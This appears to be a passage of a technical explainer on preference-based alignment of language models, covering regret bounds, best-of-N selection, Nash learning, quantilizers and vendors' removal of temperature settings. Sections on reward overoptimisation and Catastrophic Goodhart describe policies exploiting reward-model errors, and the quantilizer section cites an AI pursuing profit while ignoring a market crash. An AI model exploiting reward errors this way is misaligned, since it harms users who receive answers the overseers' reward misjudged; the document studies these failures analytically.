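These results agree with the theory, but the problem is an easy one. Kang tried randomly generated problems until one, the 47th, had a gap of at least 0.2 between the best and second-best action for all 20,000 prompts. Its average gap is 1.9, at which the best action wins 87% of comparisons with the second-best. According to the fitted exponential curve, average regret is already down to about 0.0001 at 100 comparisons, so the curves are being compared on the few mistakes that remain. Kang acknowledges that the fitted class also violates the margin assumption, because it contains a reward that rates all actions equally.

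The uniform reference also means that the highest-reward action is always the tilted policy's most likely action, so the simulation can't reproduce a case like the running example, where the two differ.

### What the remaining regret measures

In a footnote, Kang contrasts bounded temperature-zero regret with KL-regularised regret that keeps growing, and concludes that the remaining regret "only reflects finite-temperature randomization". This is wrong as stated, because the optimal tilted policy is itself random and has zero KL-regularised regret. The remaining regret comes from error in the learned probabilities.

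In the example with two answers and a gap of 1, the optimal policy at β = 1 gives the better answer 73% of the time. A learned policy that gives it 80% of the time is less random but has a regret of about 0.013. The footnote is right that the remaining regret does not come from continued exploration. Kang's revised paper on ordinary alignment gives a better description, in which the learner may already have settled on the top answer while it is still correcting the probabilities in the rest of the policy.

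These remaining errors matter when users receive randomly sampled answers, because an overrated bad answer, like A in the table, does harm even if it never ranks first. When a reward model selects every answer, only errors at the top of the ranking matter.

### Users who disagree

Kang's paper on personalised alignment extends the bounded-regret result to users with different tastes. Every answer has hidden features $\phi(x,y)$ that are the same for all users. User $i$ weights them with a personal vector $\lambda_i$, so the reward is $\lambda_i\cdot\phi(x,y)$. The learner has to estimate both the features and the weights from comparisons.

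The paper's user-diversity condition requires that the users' weights, taken together, make any feature error that would change someone's top answer visible in their choices. If the features were clarity and brevity and every user cared only about clarity, comparisons would provide no information about brevity. It is enough for the matrix $\mathbb{E}[\lambda_i\lambda_i^{\top}]$ to have full rank, meaning that no combination of features is irrelevant to all users.

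Kang proves that greedy training has bounded temperature-zero regret if the user diversity condition holds. If the condition fails, every learner in a broad class has regret that grows at least like $\log T$. The paper therefore calls user diversity necessary and sufficient for bounded regret.

However, the claim that diversity is necessary seems to have little content. The paper's offline theorem derives exponentially falling regret from compactness and the margin, without mentioning diversity, and these two assumptions appear to imply it. If diversity failed, there would be pairs of candidate models with ever closer rewards but different top answers. By compactness, some of these pairs would approach a common reward. But the margin guarantees that sufficiently similar rewards have the same top answer, so such pairs can't exist. The case with logarithmic regret therefore seems never to arise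 under the theorem's assumptions.

The accompanying simulation has ten users and one run of 400,000 rounds at each of three values of β. Regret builds up early and then levels off. The online test covers only a problem that satisfies the diversity condition, so it provides no evidence about what happens without diversity.

### From the top-ranked answer to best-of-N

Temperature-zero regret describes a system that ranks complete answers with a reward model, not a chatbot that decodes greedily.

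The same holds for DPO, where the reward is implicit in the policy. Kang's bounded-regret result also covers an idealised online version of DPO, because exact optimisation makes its loss identical to that of reward fitting. But the implicit reward ranks first the answer whose probability training has raised by the largest factor, $\hat\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$. In the running example at β = 1, ideal training multiplies the probability of A by 0.6, that of B by 1.6 and that of C by 4.2. C therefore ranks first, although A remains the most probable answer.

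Best-of-N puts the rule into practice. If the model gives top-reward answers with total probability $p$, then $N$ draws include at least one with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. If $p$ is one in a million, an even chance takes about 693,000 draws. In the running example, a better-than-even chance of getting C takes 14 draws from the reference but only 3 from the tilted policy at β = 1, so training can reduce the number of draws that selection needs.

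With feasible numbers of draws, best-of-N stays fairly close to the reference model it samples from. It can raise an answer's probability by at most a factor of $N$. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) cite an upper bound of $\log N - 1 + 1/N$ on its KL divergence from the reference model in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*. For 1,000 draws the bound is 5.9, whereas a policy that always outputs one text with a log-probability of −200 under the reference model has a divergence of 200.

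The gains from extra draws also diminish. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of $N$ draws is on average at most $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean, a standard result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses in its analysis. Increasing $N$ from 100 to 10,000 raises this bound only from 3.0 to 4.3 standard deviations.

Aminian and colleagues analyse a softer version of best-of-N that connects it to the tilted policy. It draws $N$ answers from the reference and picks one at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}$. (Their β is the inverse of the one here.) This becomes best-of-N as β goes to zero with $N$ fixed, and approaches the tilted policy as $N$ grows with β fixed. The temperature-zero selector requires both unlimited draws and a β of zero.

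### When more draws make answers worse

Extra draws never hurt if the reward is perfect, but they can if it is learned, because each one is another chance to produce an answer that the reward model overrates. Suppose the reward model gives an undeserved top score to one draw in a thousand. The highest-scoring of 10 draws is then one of these bad answers about 1% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 about 63% of the time.

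Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out the trade-off. They compare best-of-N with some good policy $\pi^g$ and prove that, once $N$ is large enough, the shortfall in true reward is at most of the order of

$$\frac{R\,C\log(R/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

Rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's mean squared error on answers from the reference. The coverage $C$ is the average of $\pi^g(y)/\pi_0(y)$ over answers from the good policy, so it is large when the reference rarely gives good answers. More draws reduce the fraction, which represents the risk of missing good answers, but increase the square root, which represents the loss from reward errors.

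With the best choice of $N$, best-of-N has a shortfall that shrinks like $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, whereas the shortfall of the best possible method shrinks like $\varepsilon$. Huang and colleagues show that this gap is a weakness of best-of-N, not the result of a loose bound. But best-of-N nearly matches the best rate if none of the good policy's answers is much rarer under the reference than under the good policy. This tends to hold when answers are simply right or wrong.

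They also propose a pessimistic rule whose weight on an answer increases linearly with its reward instead of exponentially. In principle, its guarantee doesn't get worse as $N$ grows. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the unaided model, Phi-3-Mini, with up to 8,192 draws per problem. The MATH problems are harder than those in GSM8K.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimistic |
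|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | +0.9% | +3.3% | +3.4% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% | +15.4% | +18.4% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% | +41.7% | +41.5% |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% | +21.7% | +26.7% |

The choice of reward model matters far more than the choice of rule. The pessimistic rule has its clearest advantage on GSM8K with the weakest reward model, where best-of-N does worse than no selection. Many other differences are within statistical error. The comparison also favours the pessimistic rule, because Huang and colleagues tuned its strength but did not tune $N$ for best-of-N.

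The bound that Aminian and colleagues derive for best-of-N does not grow with $N$, which seems to contradict this, but they use the reward model's largest error on any answer, while Huang and colleagues use its average error. If no error exceeds δ, the answer ranked first is at most 2δ worse than the best one, however many answers are compared. A small average error does not guarantee this, because errors can still be large on rare answers, which are more likely to be sampled when $N$ is large.

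Aminian and colleagues also tested their softer rule with a small language model on prompts that invite harmful replies, using another language model as the judge. When the reward model was weak, best-of-N selected worse replies at large $N$, and the softer rule reduced this decline.

How well best-of-N performs also depends on the metric. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses the win rate against an ordinary sample instead of average reward. It measures the reward model's error by how often the model misjudges which of two random answers is better. A rare answer with an extreme reward can shift an average a lot but counts as only one win or loss in a win rate. Measured this way, best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

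Taking too many draws still hurts, so Sriraman and Block propose choosing at random from a fixed top fraction of the draws instead of taking the one with the highest score. Their guarantee for this rule doesn't get worse as $N$ grows. The rule also gives up very little, since a random pick from the top 1% scores higher on the learned reward than an ordinary sample 99.5% of the time.

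## When is a randomised policy better than any deterministic one?

If the reward is correct and the user takes a single answer, no randomised policy can beat the best deterministic one. A policy's expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y),$$

which is an average of the rewards of individual answers, and an average can't exceed the largest of the numbers in it. In the running example every policy earns at most 2, and always answering C earns exactly 2. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call this result "almost trivial". (The KL-penalised objective does favour a random policy, but only because always giving one answer incurs a larger penalty.)

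Randomness can therefore help only where the argument doesn't apply. That can happen when majority preferences don't correspond to any reward, when users want different things, when the reward is wrong, or when someone makes several attempts. Researchers have defended randomised policies on all of these grounds, with mixed success.

### Preferences that form a circle

Suppose a third of users rank three answers in the order $y_1, y_2, y_3$, another third in the order $y_2, y_3, y_1$, and the rest in the order $y_3, y_1, y_2$. Two thirds of users then prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, two thirds $y_2$ to $y_3$, and two thirds $y_3$ to $y_1$. Each user's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form what voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, point out that no reward can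 reproduce these preferences, since it would have to satisfy $r(y_1) > r(y_2) > r(y_3) > r(y_1)$. They prove that, if there are no tied votes, a reward can match every majority preference exactly when there is no cycle.

Any fixed answer loses to one of the others by two votes to one, but a policy that gives each answer a third of the time ties with each of them on average. Against $y_1$, for example, it gets half the votes when it also draws $y_1$, a third when it draws $y_2$ and two thirds when it draws $y_3$, which averages to half.

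An unbeaten distribution of this kind is a maximal lottery. Let $M(y,y')$ be the share of people who prefer $y$ to $y'$ minus the share who prefer $y'$ to $y$. A maximal lottery $p$ satisfies

$$\sum_y p(y)\, M(y,y') \ge 0 \quad \text{for every answer } y'.$$

At least one such lottery always exists when there are finitely many answers. If three answers form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin of victory between the other two.

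Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, turned this idea into a training method. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts how likely a person is to prefer the first. They then look for the policy that does best against its most damaging opponent:

$$\pi^{\mathrm{Nash}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

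where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a person prefers an answer from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. The name refers to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in a game such that neither player gains by changing only their own. In one version of the training, the model's answers compete with those of a blend of the current and initial models, and the predicted chance of winning serves as the reward. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove that without a KL penalty the solution is a maximal lottery.

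With a KL penalty on both players, the solution is again a tilted policy, as Wu and colleagues note. Against a fixed opponent, the chance of winning acts as an ordinary reward, so the best reply is the usual tilt. At the equilibrium the opponent is the policy itself, which gives

$$\pi^{\mathrm{Nash}}(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi^{\mathrm{Nash}})/\beta}.$$

In the symmetric circle, every answer has a 50% chance of beating an answer drawn from the even mixture. So with a uniform reference, the policy stays evenly mixed however small β is.

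Training on a reward can also be unstable when preferences are circular. In an example from Munos and colleagues, there are three types of people, and each type cares about only one pair of answers and otherwise picks at random. Type 1 always prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, type 2 prefers $y_1$ to $y_3$, and type 3 prefers $y_3$ to $y_2$. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, a fitted reward ranks $y_1$ first, so the policy that maximises it always gives $y_1$. If the shares change to 40%, 30% and 30%, that policy always gives $y_2$ instead. The Nash solution's probabilities for $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ change much less, from 35%, 35% and 30% to 30%, 30% and 40%.

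Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the difference by using 2,048 simulated votes to train Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, to name a favourite colour. When the preferences were circular, the model always answered green by the end of reward-based training, while a game-based method produced each of the three colours about 33% of the time. A perfectly fitted reward would have scored the colours equally, and the ideal KL-tilted policy would then have kept the reference model's proportions. The researchers attribute the result to chance differences in the fitted reward, which make one colour look slightly better and which training amplifies unless a penalty or early stopping limits the effect.

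Randomising has no advantage if one answer beats each of the others in a majority vote. Liu and colleagues prove that the Nash solution then always gives that answer, even if the other answers form a cycle, and that without such a winner no deterministic solution exists (again assuming no ties). In one of their examples, three answers beat each other in a circle, but a fourth beats them with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote, so the Nash solution always gives the fourth.

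Game-based training can still be an improvement in such cases, but not because of randomness. In another test by Maura-Rivero and colleagues, three people out of five rank blue first, red second and green third, and the other two rank red first, green second and blue third. Blue beats each other colour by three votes to two, and the game-based method learned to answer blue almost always, while the reward-based method learned to answer red. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains that an unrestricted Bradley–Terry reward ranks answers by their average share of the vote over all pairings. Here red wins 7 of the 15 votes and blue wins 6.

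Liu and colleagues drew random shares for the six possible rankings of three answers, and about 6% of the draws produced a cycle, leaving no overall winner. They also prove that with many answers and a fixed number of raters, a cycle becomes almost certain and an overall winner becomes rare. Their theorem assumes that each rater's ranking comes from a random process in which the chance of placing $y$ above $y'$ follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Under that assumption, the whole population has no cycle unless some answers are exactly equal in appeal, so the cycles in the theorem come from the small number of raters.

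There is little data on real preferences. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the replies of two unnamed models, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) finds that GPT-4 beat every other selected model, even though the votes did not fit a complete ranking. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) cautions that pooling such votes across prompts and voters can itself create cycles. Both papers compare models, whereas the argument for mixing needs cycles among answers to the same prompt. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles among such answers when AI models rather than people were the judges, in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

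Even when preferences are truly circular, mixing has limited benefit. Against any fixed opponent, some single answer does at least as well as the mixture, because the mixture's score is an average of its answers' scores. In the symmetric example, every policy, random or not, gives on average a third of users their first choice, a third their second and a third their last. The mixture's only advantage there is that every user has the same chance of each outcome.

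Average satisfaction provides a better argument for lotteries. Suppose each user's true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and users vote by the Bradley–Terry formula with reward differences multiplied by a large number $s$. Always giving the answer with the highest fitted reward can then make average satisfaction lower than the best possible by a factor of at least about $s$. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a maximal lottery lowers it by a factor of at most about $s/2$, and no method can guarantee a smaller loss from one comparison per person. But this compares the lottery with only one deterministic rule, and others might do as well.

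### Users who want different things

Maximal lotteries don't help a minority when a majority prefers one answer. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers, both reward maximisation and Nash learning give that answer every time. Xiao and colleagues call the near-disappearance of minority preferences "preference collapse".

A KL-tilted policy can distort the balance of opinion even when the reward is perfect. Suppose 60% of people would prefer a recommendation of coffee and 40% would prefer tea, giving odds of 1.5 for coffee. The tilt then multiplies the reference odds by $1.5^{1/\beta}$. At β = 1, if the reference recommends coffee 90% of the time, the policy recommends it 93% of the time, and if the reference recommends it 10% of the time, the policy does so 14% of the time. At β = 0.1, the policy recommends coffee 98% of the time even if the reference is evenly split. The policy matches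 the votes if the reference is evenly split and β = 1.

Real reference models rarely give two answers similar probabilities. When Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of answers from each of two open models, the model usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, whereas the reward model's predicted votes were much more balanced. They suspect this is partly because the answers differ in length.

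Their remedy is to aim for the policy $\pi(y) = e^{r(y)}/\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}$, under which any two answers appear in the same ratio as their votes. To find a training objective with this solution, they replace the KL penalty with an unknown function $R$ of the answer's probability and maximise the average of $r(y) + R(\pi(y))$. At the optimum, a small shift of probability between answers must bring no gain, so $r(y) + R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi)$ has to be the same for every answer. Under the target policy, $r(y)$ equals $\log\pi(y)$ plus a constant. Substituting this gives

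$$\frac{d}{d\pi}\big(\pi R(\pi)\big) = -\log\pi + \text{constant}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R(\pi) = -\log\pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ don't affect which policy is best. The average of $-\log\pi$ is the entropy of the policy, so the new objective is expected reward plus entropy. This is the maximum-entropy case, with a uniform reference and β fixed at 1.

A uniform reference works poorly on real text because most strings of tokens are meaningless and the reward model has not learned to score them low enough. The plain version of the method made OPT-1.3B, a small open model, produce unreadable text with a perplexity of about 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard training. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns lower probability to its own text. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy term only to answers to which the reference assigns high enough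 probability, and keep the usual KL penalty for the rest.

They tested this version on a public dataset of human preferences. For each test prompt, they generated two answers and measured the KL divergence between how the trained model split probability between them and the split the reward model predicted. The new method reduced the average divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. These are clear improvements, but the splits are still far from matching. For comparison, the divergence is only 0.69 when people are evenly split between two answers and a model always gives the same one. The models trained with the new method also tended to have lower entropy than those trained with the standard penalty, so they were not more varied in that sense. The target was the reward model's predictions rather than the views of actual people.

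Game-based training doesn't solve the problem either. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies games whose payoffs are functions of the vote shares. Many of these games produce a mixture of answers whenever no answer beats all others, but no smooth payoff function can guarantee a unique solution that matches the population's shares, even when the Bradley–Terry model holds.

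Matching also depends on how many ways an opinion can be worded. If coffee and tea are equally popular but nine equally good texts recommend coffee and only one recommends tea, the target policy recommends coffee 90% of the time.

A more basic objection is that random answers don't give individual users what they want. In the 60–40 example, always recommending coffee satisfies 60% of users, while recommending it 60% of the time satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. If each user's preference is known or can be asked for, the model can satisfy everyone. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes methods that estimate a user's tastes from a few comparisons, and others that present several viewpoints together. It also notes that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe.

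Xiao and colleagues motivate matching with the example of a restaurant chain that must choose between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, and needs to know whether customers split 90–10 or 20–80. If a model sampled in those proportions, the chain could learn the split after many queries, but it could learn it at once from a single fixed answer stating the percentages. Sampling in proportion makes more sense when many people use the same model for creative work and the aim is variety across all the answers rather than the best answer for any one person.

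### A reward that is wrong

Random sampling can also limit the damage from an incorrect reward. Let $h(y) \ge 0$ be the harm an answer does, which the reward model may miss entirely, and suppose rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. The tilt formula gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{\ast}}[h] = \frac{\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\,h(y)}{\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}} \le \frac{e^{r_{\max}/\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[h]}{e^{r_{\min}/\beta}} = e^{(r_{\max}-r_{\min})/\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[h].$$

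The tilted policy's expected harm is therefore at most $e^{(r_{\max}-r_{\min})/\beta}$ times the reference policy's. With a reward range of 1 and β = 0.1, if the reference policy does serious harm once in a billion answers, the tilted policy does so at most about once in 45,000. At β = 0.001 the factor is $e^{1000}$, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

Always giving one answer $y$ can multiply the reference's expected harm by as much as $1/\pi_0(y)$, which happens if $y$ is the only harmful answer. For a text with a log-probability of −200, this factor is $e^{200}$. The factor can be this large only because the text is so rare under the reference. Always giving an answer that the reference gives half the time can at most double the harm.

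In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor proposed a rule that controls this factor directly. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, gives the motivating example of a program that must make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks possible answers by the imperfect score and draws at random from the top fraction $q$ of the reference distribution. An answer above the cut-off gets probability $\pi_0(y)/q$, one below it gets zero, and one on the boundary gets the remaining probability. At $q = 1$ this is the reference policy, and as $q$ goes to zero it approaches the highest-scoring answer. Because no answer is more than $1/q$ times as probable as under the reference policy, expected harm is at most $1/q$ times as high.

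Suppose that in the running example C is harmful and the others are not.

| Policy | Probability of C | Harm relative to reference | Expected learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.05 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Tilted, β = 1 | 0.21 | 4.2 | 0.81 |
| Quantilizer, $q$ = 0.237 | 0.21 | 4.2 | 1.21 |
| Quantilizer, $q$ = 0.1 | 0.50 | 10 | 1.50 |
| Always C | 1 | 20 | 2 |

At the same level of harm, the quantilizer gets a higher learned reward than the tilted policy because it never chooses A. No policy that limits each answer to $1/q$ times its reference probability can get a higher learned reward. Sriraman and Block's method of choosing at random from the top draws is a practical approximation to the quantilizer.

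Both guarantees are relative to the reference, so they offer little protection if the reference is unsafe. They can also weaken quickly when an agent takes many steps. If it quantilizes separately at each of nine steps with $q = 0.1$, a particular sequence of actions can become a billion times as probable as under the reference.

The averaging argument also partly applies here. If a developer could assign a probability to every way the reward might be wrong, they could calculate each answer's expected true reward, and always giving the answer with the highest value would be optimal. Randomising is useful when nobody can supply those probabilities and the developer wants a guarantee that holds whichever answers turn out to be harmful.

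The bound for the tilted policy requires rewards with a limited range. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso show that a KL penalty can fail completely without this limit. This can happen when the reward error is heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an error larger than $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $t$.

Suppose the chance that a reference answer has a learned reward above $t$ is $1/t^2$ for large $t$, purely because of errors. Consider a policy that behaves like the reference 99.9% of the time and otherwise samples only from the reference's answers with a learned reward above one million. Its average learned reward rises by about 1,000 or more, while its KL divergence from the reference is at most $0.001 \times \log 10^{12} \approx 0.028$. Raising the threshold and using it less often can make the average learned reward arbitrarily large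 and the divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Yet nearly all of the policy's answers still match the reference's behaviour, so true quality hardly improves. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty does yield high true quality if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality.

The open reward models examined appeared to have light-tailed reward distributions, so the problem may not affect ordinary chatbot training, but future sources of reward could behave differently. Capping the reward is a simple precaution that restores a limited range and, with it, the harm bound. Extreme scores don't distort quantilizers, because they use only the ranking.

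Another option is a penalty that reacts more strongly to large increases in probability, such as the chi-squared divergence, $\sum_y \pi(y)^2/\pi_0(y) - 1$. For the policy in the example it is about one million, compared with 0.028 for the KL divergence. If the reward error has a finite variance under the reference, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality also limits how much the average error can grow:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e]\big| \le \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\;\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_0}(e)}.$$

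The pessimistic rule of Huang and colleagues comes from a penalty of this kind.

### Several attempts with a checker

Randomness is most clearly useful in practice when someone can try repeatedly and recognise a success, for example by running tests on a program. If each independent draw succeeds with probability 0.3, at least one of ten succeeds with probability $1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97$. A policy that always gives the same answer gains nothing from repetition. The averaging argument doesn't apply here because the result depends on the best of the ten answers, not their average.

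The gain from drawing several answers depends on how a model's successes are spread across problems. If it has a 30% chance of solving each problem on any draw, ten independent draws solve about 97% of the problems. But if it always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the rest, ten draws still solve only 30%. Most real sets of problems lie in between, so the average success rate for single draws isn't enough to predict the success rate for ten.

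The benefit of a randomised policy comes from variety, and randomness is just an easy way to get it. Suppose exactly one of three answers is correct, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and there are two attempts. Giving the first answer twice succeeds 60% of the time. Independent draws succeed at most 70% of the time, by choosing the first answer two thirds of the time and the second one third. Trying the first answer and then the second succeeds 90% of the time, without randomness. Some fixed list of attempts is always at least as good as a random one, because the success rate of a random list is an average over fixed lists. But sampling again is much easier than finding a good list of long solutions that differ in substance.

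The checker also has to be reliable. If it wrongly accepts 5% of incorrect answers and the user takes the first answer it accepts, the chance of ending up with a correct answer within ten draws falls from 97% to 88%. More draws can't raise it above about 90%, because roughly one in ten accepted answers is wrong. More draws also raise the chance that the model complies with a harmful request, which helps someone who keeps repeating one.

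## Can deployed models be run at temperature zero?

Developers can no longer set T = 0 on most of the newest commercial models. Anthropic rejects the setting, Google ignores it or tells developers to remove it, and OpenAI has rejected it for most uses of its reasoning models. Anyone can still run an open-weight model at T = 0 on their own hardware. Even then, rounding errors can make the same prompt produce different texts.

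### Anthropic

Developers send prompts and settings to commercial models through an API (application programming interface). Anthropic's API stopped accepting changes to the decoding temperature with Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, the API returns an error if a request to this model or a later one sets `temperature`, `top_p` or `top_k` to anything but the default. The `top_k` setting limits each draw to the k most probable tokens, and `top_p` limits it to the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to p. Removing `temperature` alone would still have allowed greedy decoding, because `top_k` = 1 always selects the most probable token.

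Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list the same restriction for Opus 4.8 in May and Sonnet 5 in June, and warn of it for the small Haiku 5.5 in October. In August, Anthropic removed the three settings from its Python library, so code that uses them with the new library fails before sending a request. As of December 2026, the restriction still applies to the company's top model, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out all three settings.

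Some older models still accept other temperatures. Sonnet 4.6 appears to, because a November 2026 release note describes what happens when a request changes the settings. But there are fewer such models as Anthropic retires old ones. It withdrew Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in June and Opus 4.1 in August, and scheduled Sonnet 4.5 for retirement at the end of November.

Anthropic doesn't explain in its guides why it removed the settings. It recommends steering the model with prompts, and offers an "effort" setting that controls how much the model thinks before answering. It correctly tells developers who used T = 0 for reproducibility that this "never guaranteed identical outputs". But a researcher might also use T = 0 to find out what the model does when it always takes its most probable token, which they can't learn by prompting.

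Watermarking may be another motive for restricting the sampling settings. Anthropic now watermarks text from several of its models, and warns in its note about Sonnet 4.6 that the watermark might be missing if a request changes these settings. Some watermarks work by slightly biasing the random choice of tokens, which is impossible if there is no random choice. This is only a guess, because Anthropic doesn't connect the two policies and restricted the settings months before it announced watermarks for these models.

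### Google

Google restricted temperature more gradually. When it released Gemini 3 in November 2025, it advised developers to keep the default of 1.0 and warned that lower values could cause looping or worse performance on complex mathematics and reasoning. On July 21, 2026, Google (2026) deprecated `temperature`, `top_p` and `top_k`. Google says the API ignores these settings for the two models released that day, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and will return an error for later generations.

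For all the Gemini 4 models, Google Cloud tells developers to remove the three settings, but doesn't specify whether a request that still includes them fails. Either way, developers can't count on the setting having any effect. The stated reason, given for the Gemini 3 models, is that the model "manages its own sampling for optimal results". Google doesn't describe how it does so. The effective temperature may therefore not be 1.0, and it could vary between requests without callers knowing. (The same guide still ends with a tip to experiment with the sampling settings, presumably left over from an earlier version.)

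Google advises users who want more determinism to write a system instruction, which applies to the whole conversation, with explicit rules for the task. This can help a lot when the rules leave little freedom, for example if they require a one-word answer from a fixed list. But the instruction changes only the distribution that the model samples from. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 with the instruction in place, it will still answer "no" in up to 40% of cases.

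### OpenAI

OpenAI was the first of the three to fix the temperature. Its API held the temperature at 1 for o1-preview, its first reasoning model, released in September 2024. The original GPT-5 models also reject any other value. Since GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, callers can set the temperature, but only with reasoning switched off. Where the temperature is fixed, OpenAI suggests adjusting the reasoning effort, verbosity or maximum length instead, but none of these is a substitute for T = 0 in the sense used here. The GPT-5 series' rules may not apply to GPT-6.

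The exception suggests that the restriction is related to long reasoning. A reasoning model writes hundreds or thousands of reasoning tokens before its answer, and the decoding temperature applies to those tokens too. Developers train such models on reasoning sampled at or near T = 1, so greedy decoding can produce text unlike any they were trained on. In 2025, the Qwen team at Alibaba similarly told users of its open-weight Qwen3 models not to decode greedily in thinking mode, because it could cause endless repetition and worse performance.

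### Silent changes and objections

A developer who receives an error at least knows that something has changed. In other cases, a program may keep requesting T = 0 and receive sampled answers without warning. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores the sampling settings for Claude Sonnet 5, whereas Anthropic's own API would reject the request. On October 8, 2026, Google began sending all requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash, which ignores the temperature. A test script written for the older model can still run, but its results now come from a different model and a different decoding rule.

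Developers have complained about the disruption. *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a forum post, reports "more gotchas than the announcement implied", including the rejected sampling settings. Others argue that Google's changes will make developers trust Gemini less and weaken its competitive position. The objection seems strongest for people who extract data or classify documents, because they want a single top-ranked answer and gain nothing from variety. It is weaker for long reasoning, if the companies are right that low temperatures make such reasoning worse.

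The table shows what happens to a request for T = 0.

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Apparently accepted |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and later, Sonnet 5, Fable 5.2 | Error |
| Claude Sonnet 5 through OpenRouter | Ignored |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Ignored |
| Gemini 4 models | Google tells developers to remove the setting |
| GPT-5 | Error |
| GPT-5.2 | Accepted only with reasoning off |
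| Open-weight model on one's own hardware | Accepted |

### What callers can do instead

A caller who can't set the temperature can still use best-of-N, which means sampling many answers and keeping the one that scores highest. This works with any API, as long as the caller can send repeated requests and score the answers.

For short conclusions, a majority vote over sampled answers comes close to the T → 0 limit. If a model concludes "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time, the majority of 101 answers will be "yes" about 98% of the time. But a vote finds the most common conclusion by adding up all the lines of reasoning that lead to it, while greedy decoding follows only one. The two can therefore disagree, for the same reason that greedy decoding can miss the mode. The vote also takes 101 times as much compute.

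Power sampling is not available on these models because it requires the caller to supply the beginning of an answer and have the model continue it. Anthropic and Google no longer accept such requests for their recent models. The sampler also needs each token's probability, which many commercial APIs don't return.

### Why T = 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers

In exact arithmetic, greedy decoding always gives the same text for the same prompt, unless two tokens tie exactly. But computers round, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, bfloat16, a number format common in language models, keeps only eight significant binary digits, so it can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. Real systems usually carry more digits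 while they add, which makes the errors smaller but doesn't remove them.

The order of additions changes because servers process many users' requests in batches. The programs that run on the graphics chip, called kernels, split up their sums differently depending on the batch size, to keep the chip busy. A user's prompt can therefore get slightly different token scores depending on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

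Small errors in the scores usually have no effect, because the top token is well ahead. But if the two highest scores are 12.001 and 12.000, an error of 0.002 can reverse their order. The model then continues from different text, and the answers can diverge completely.

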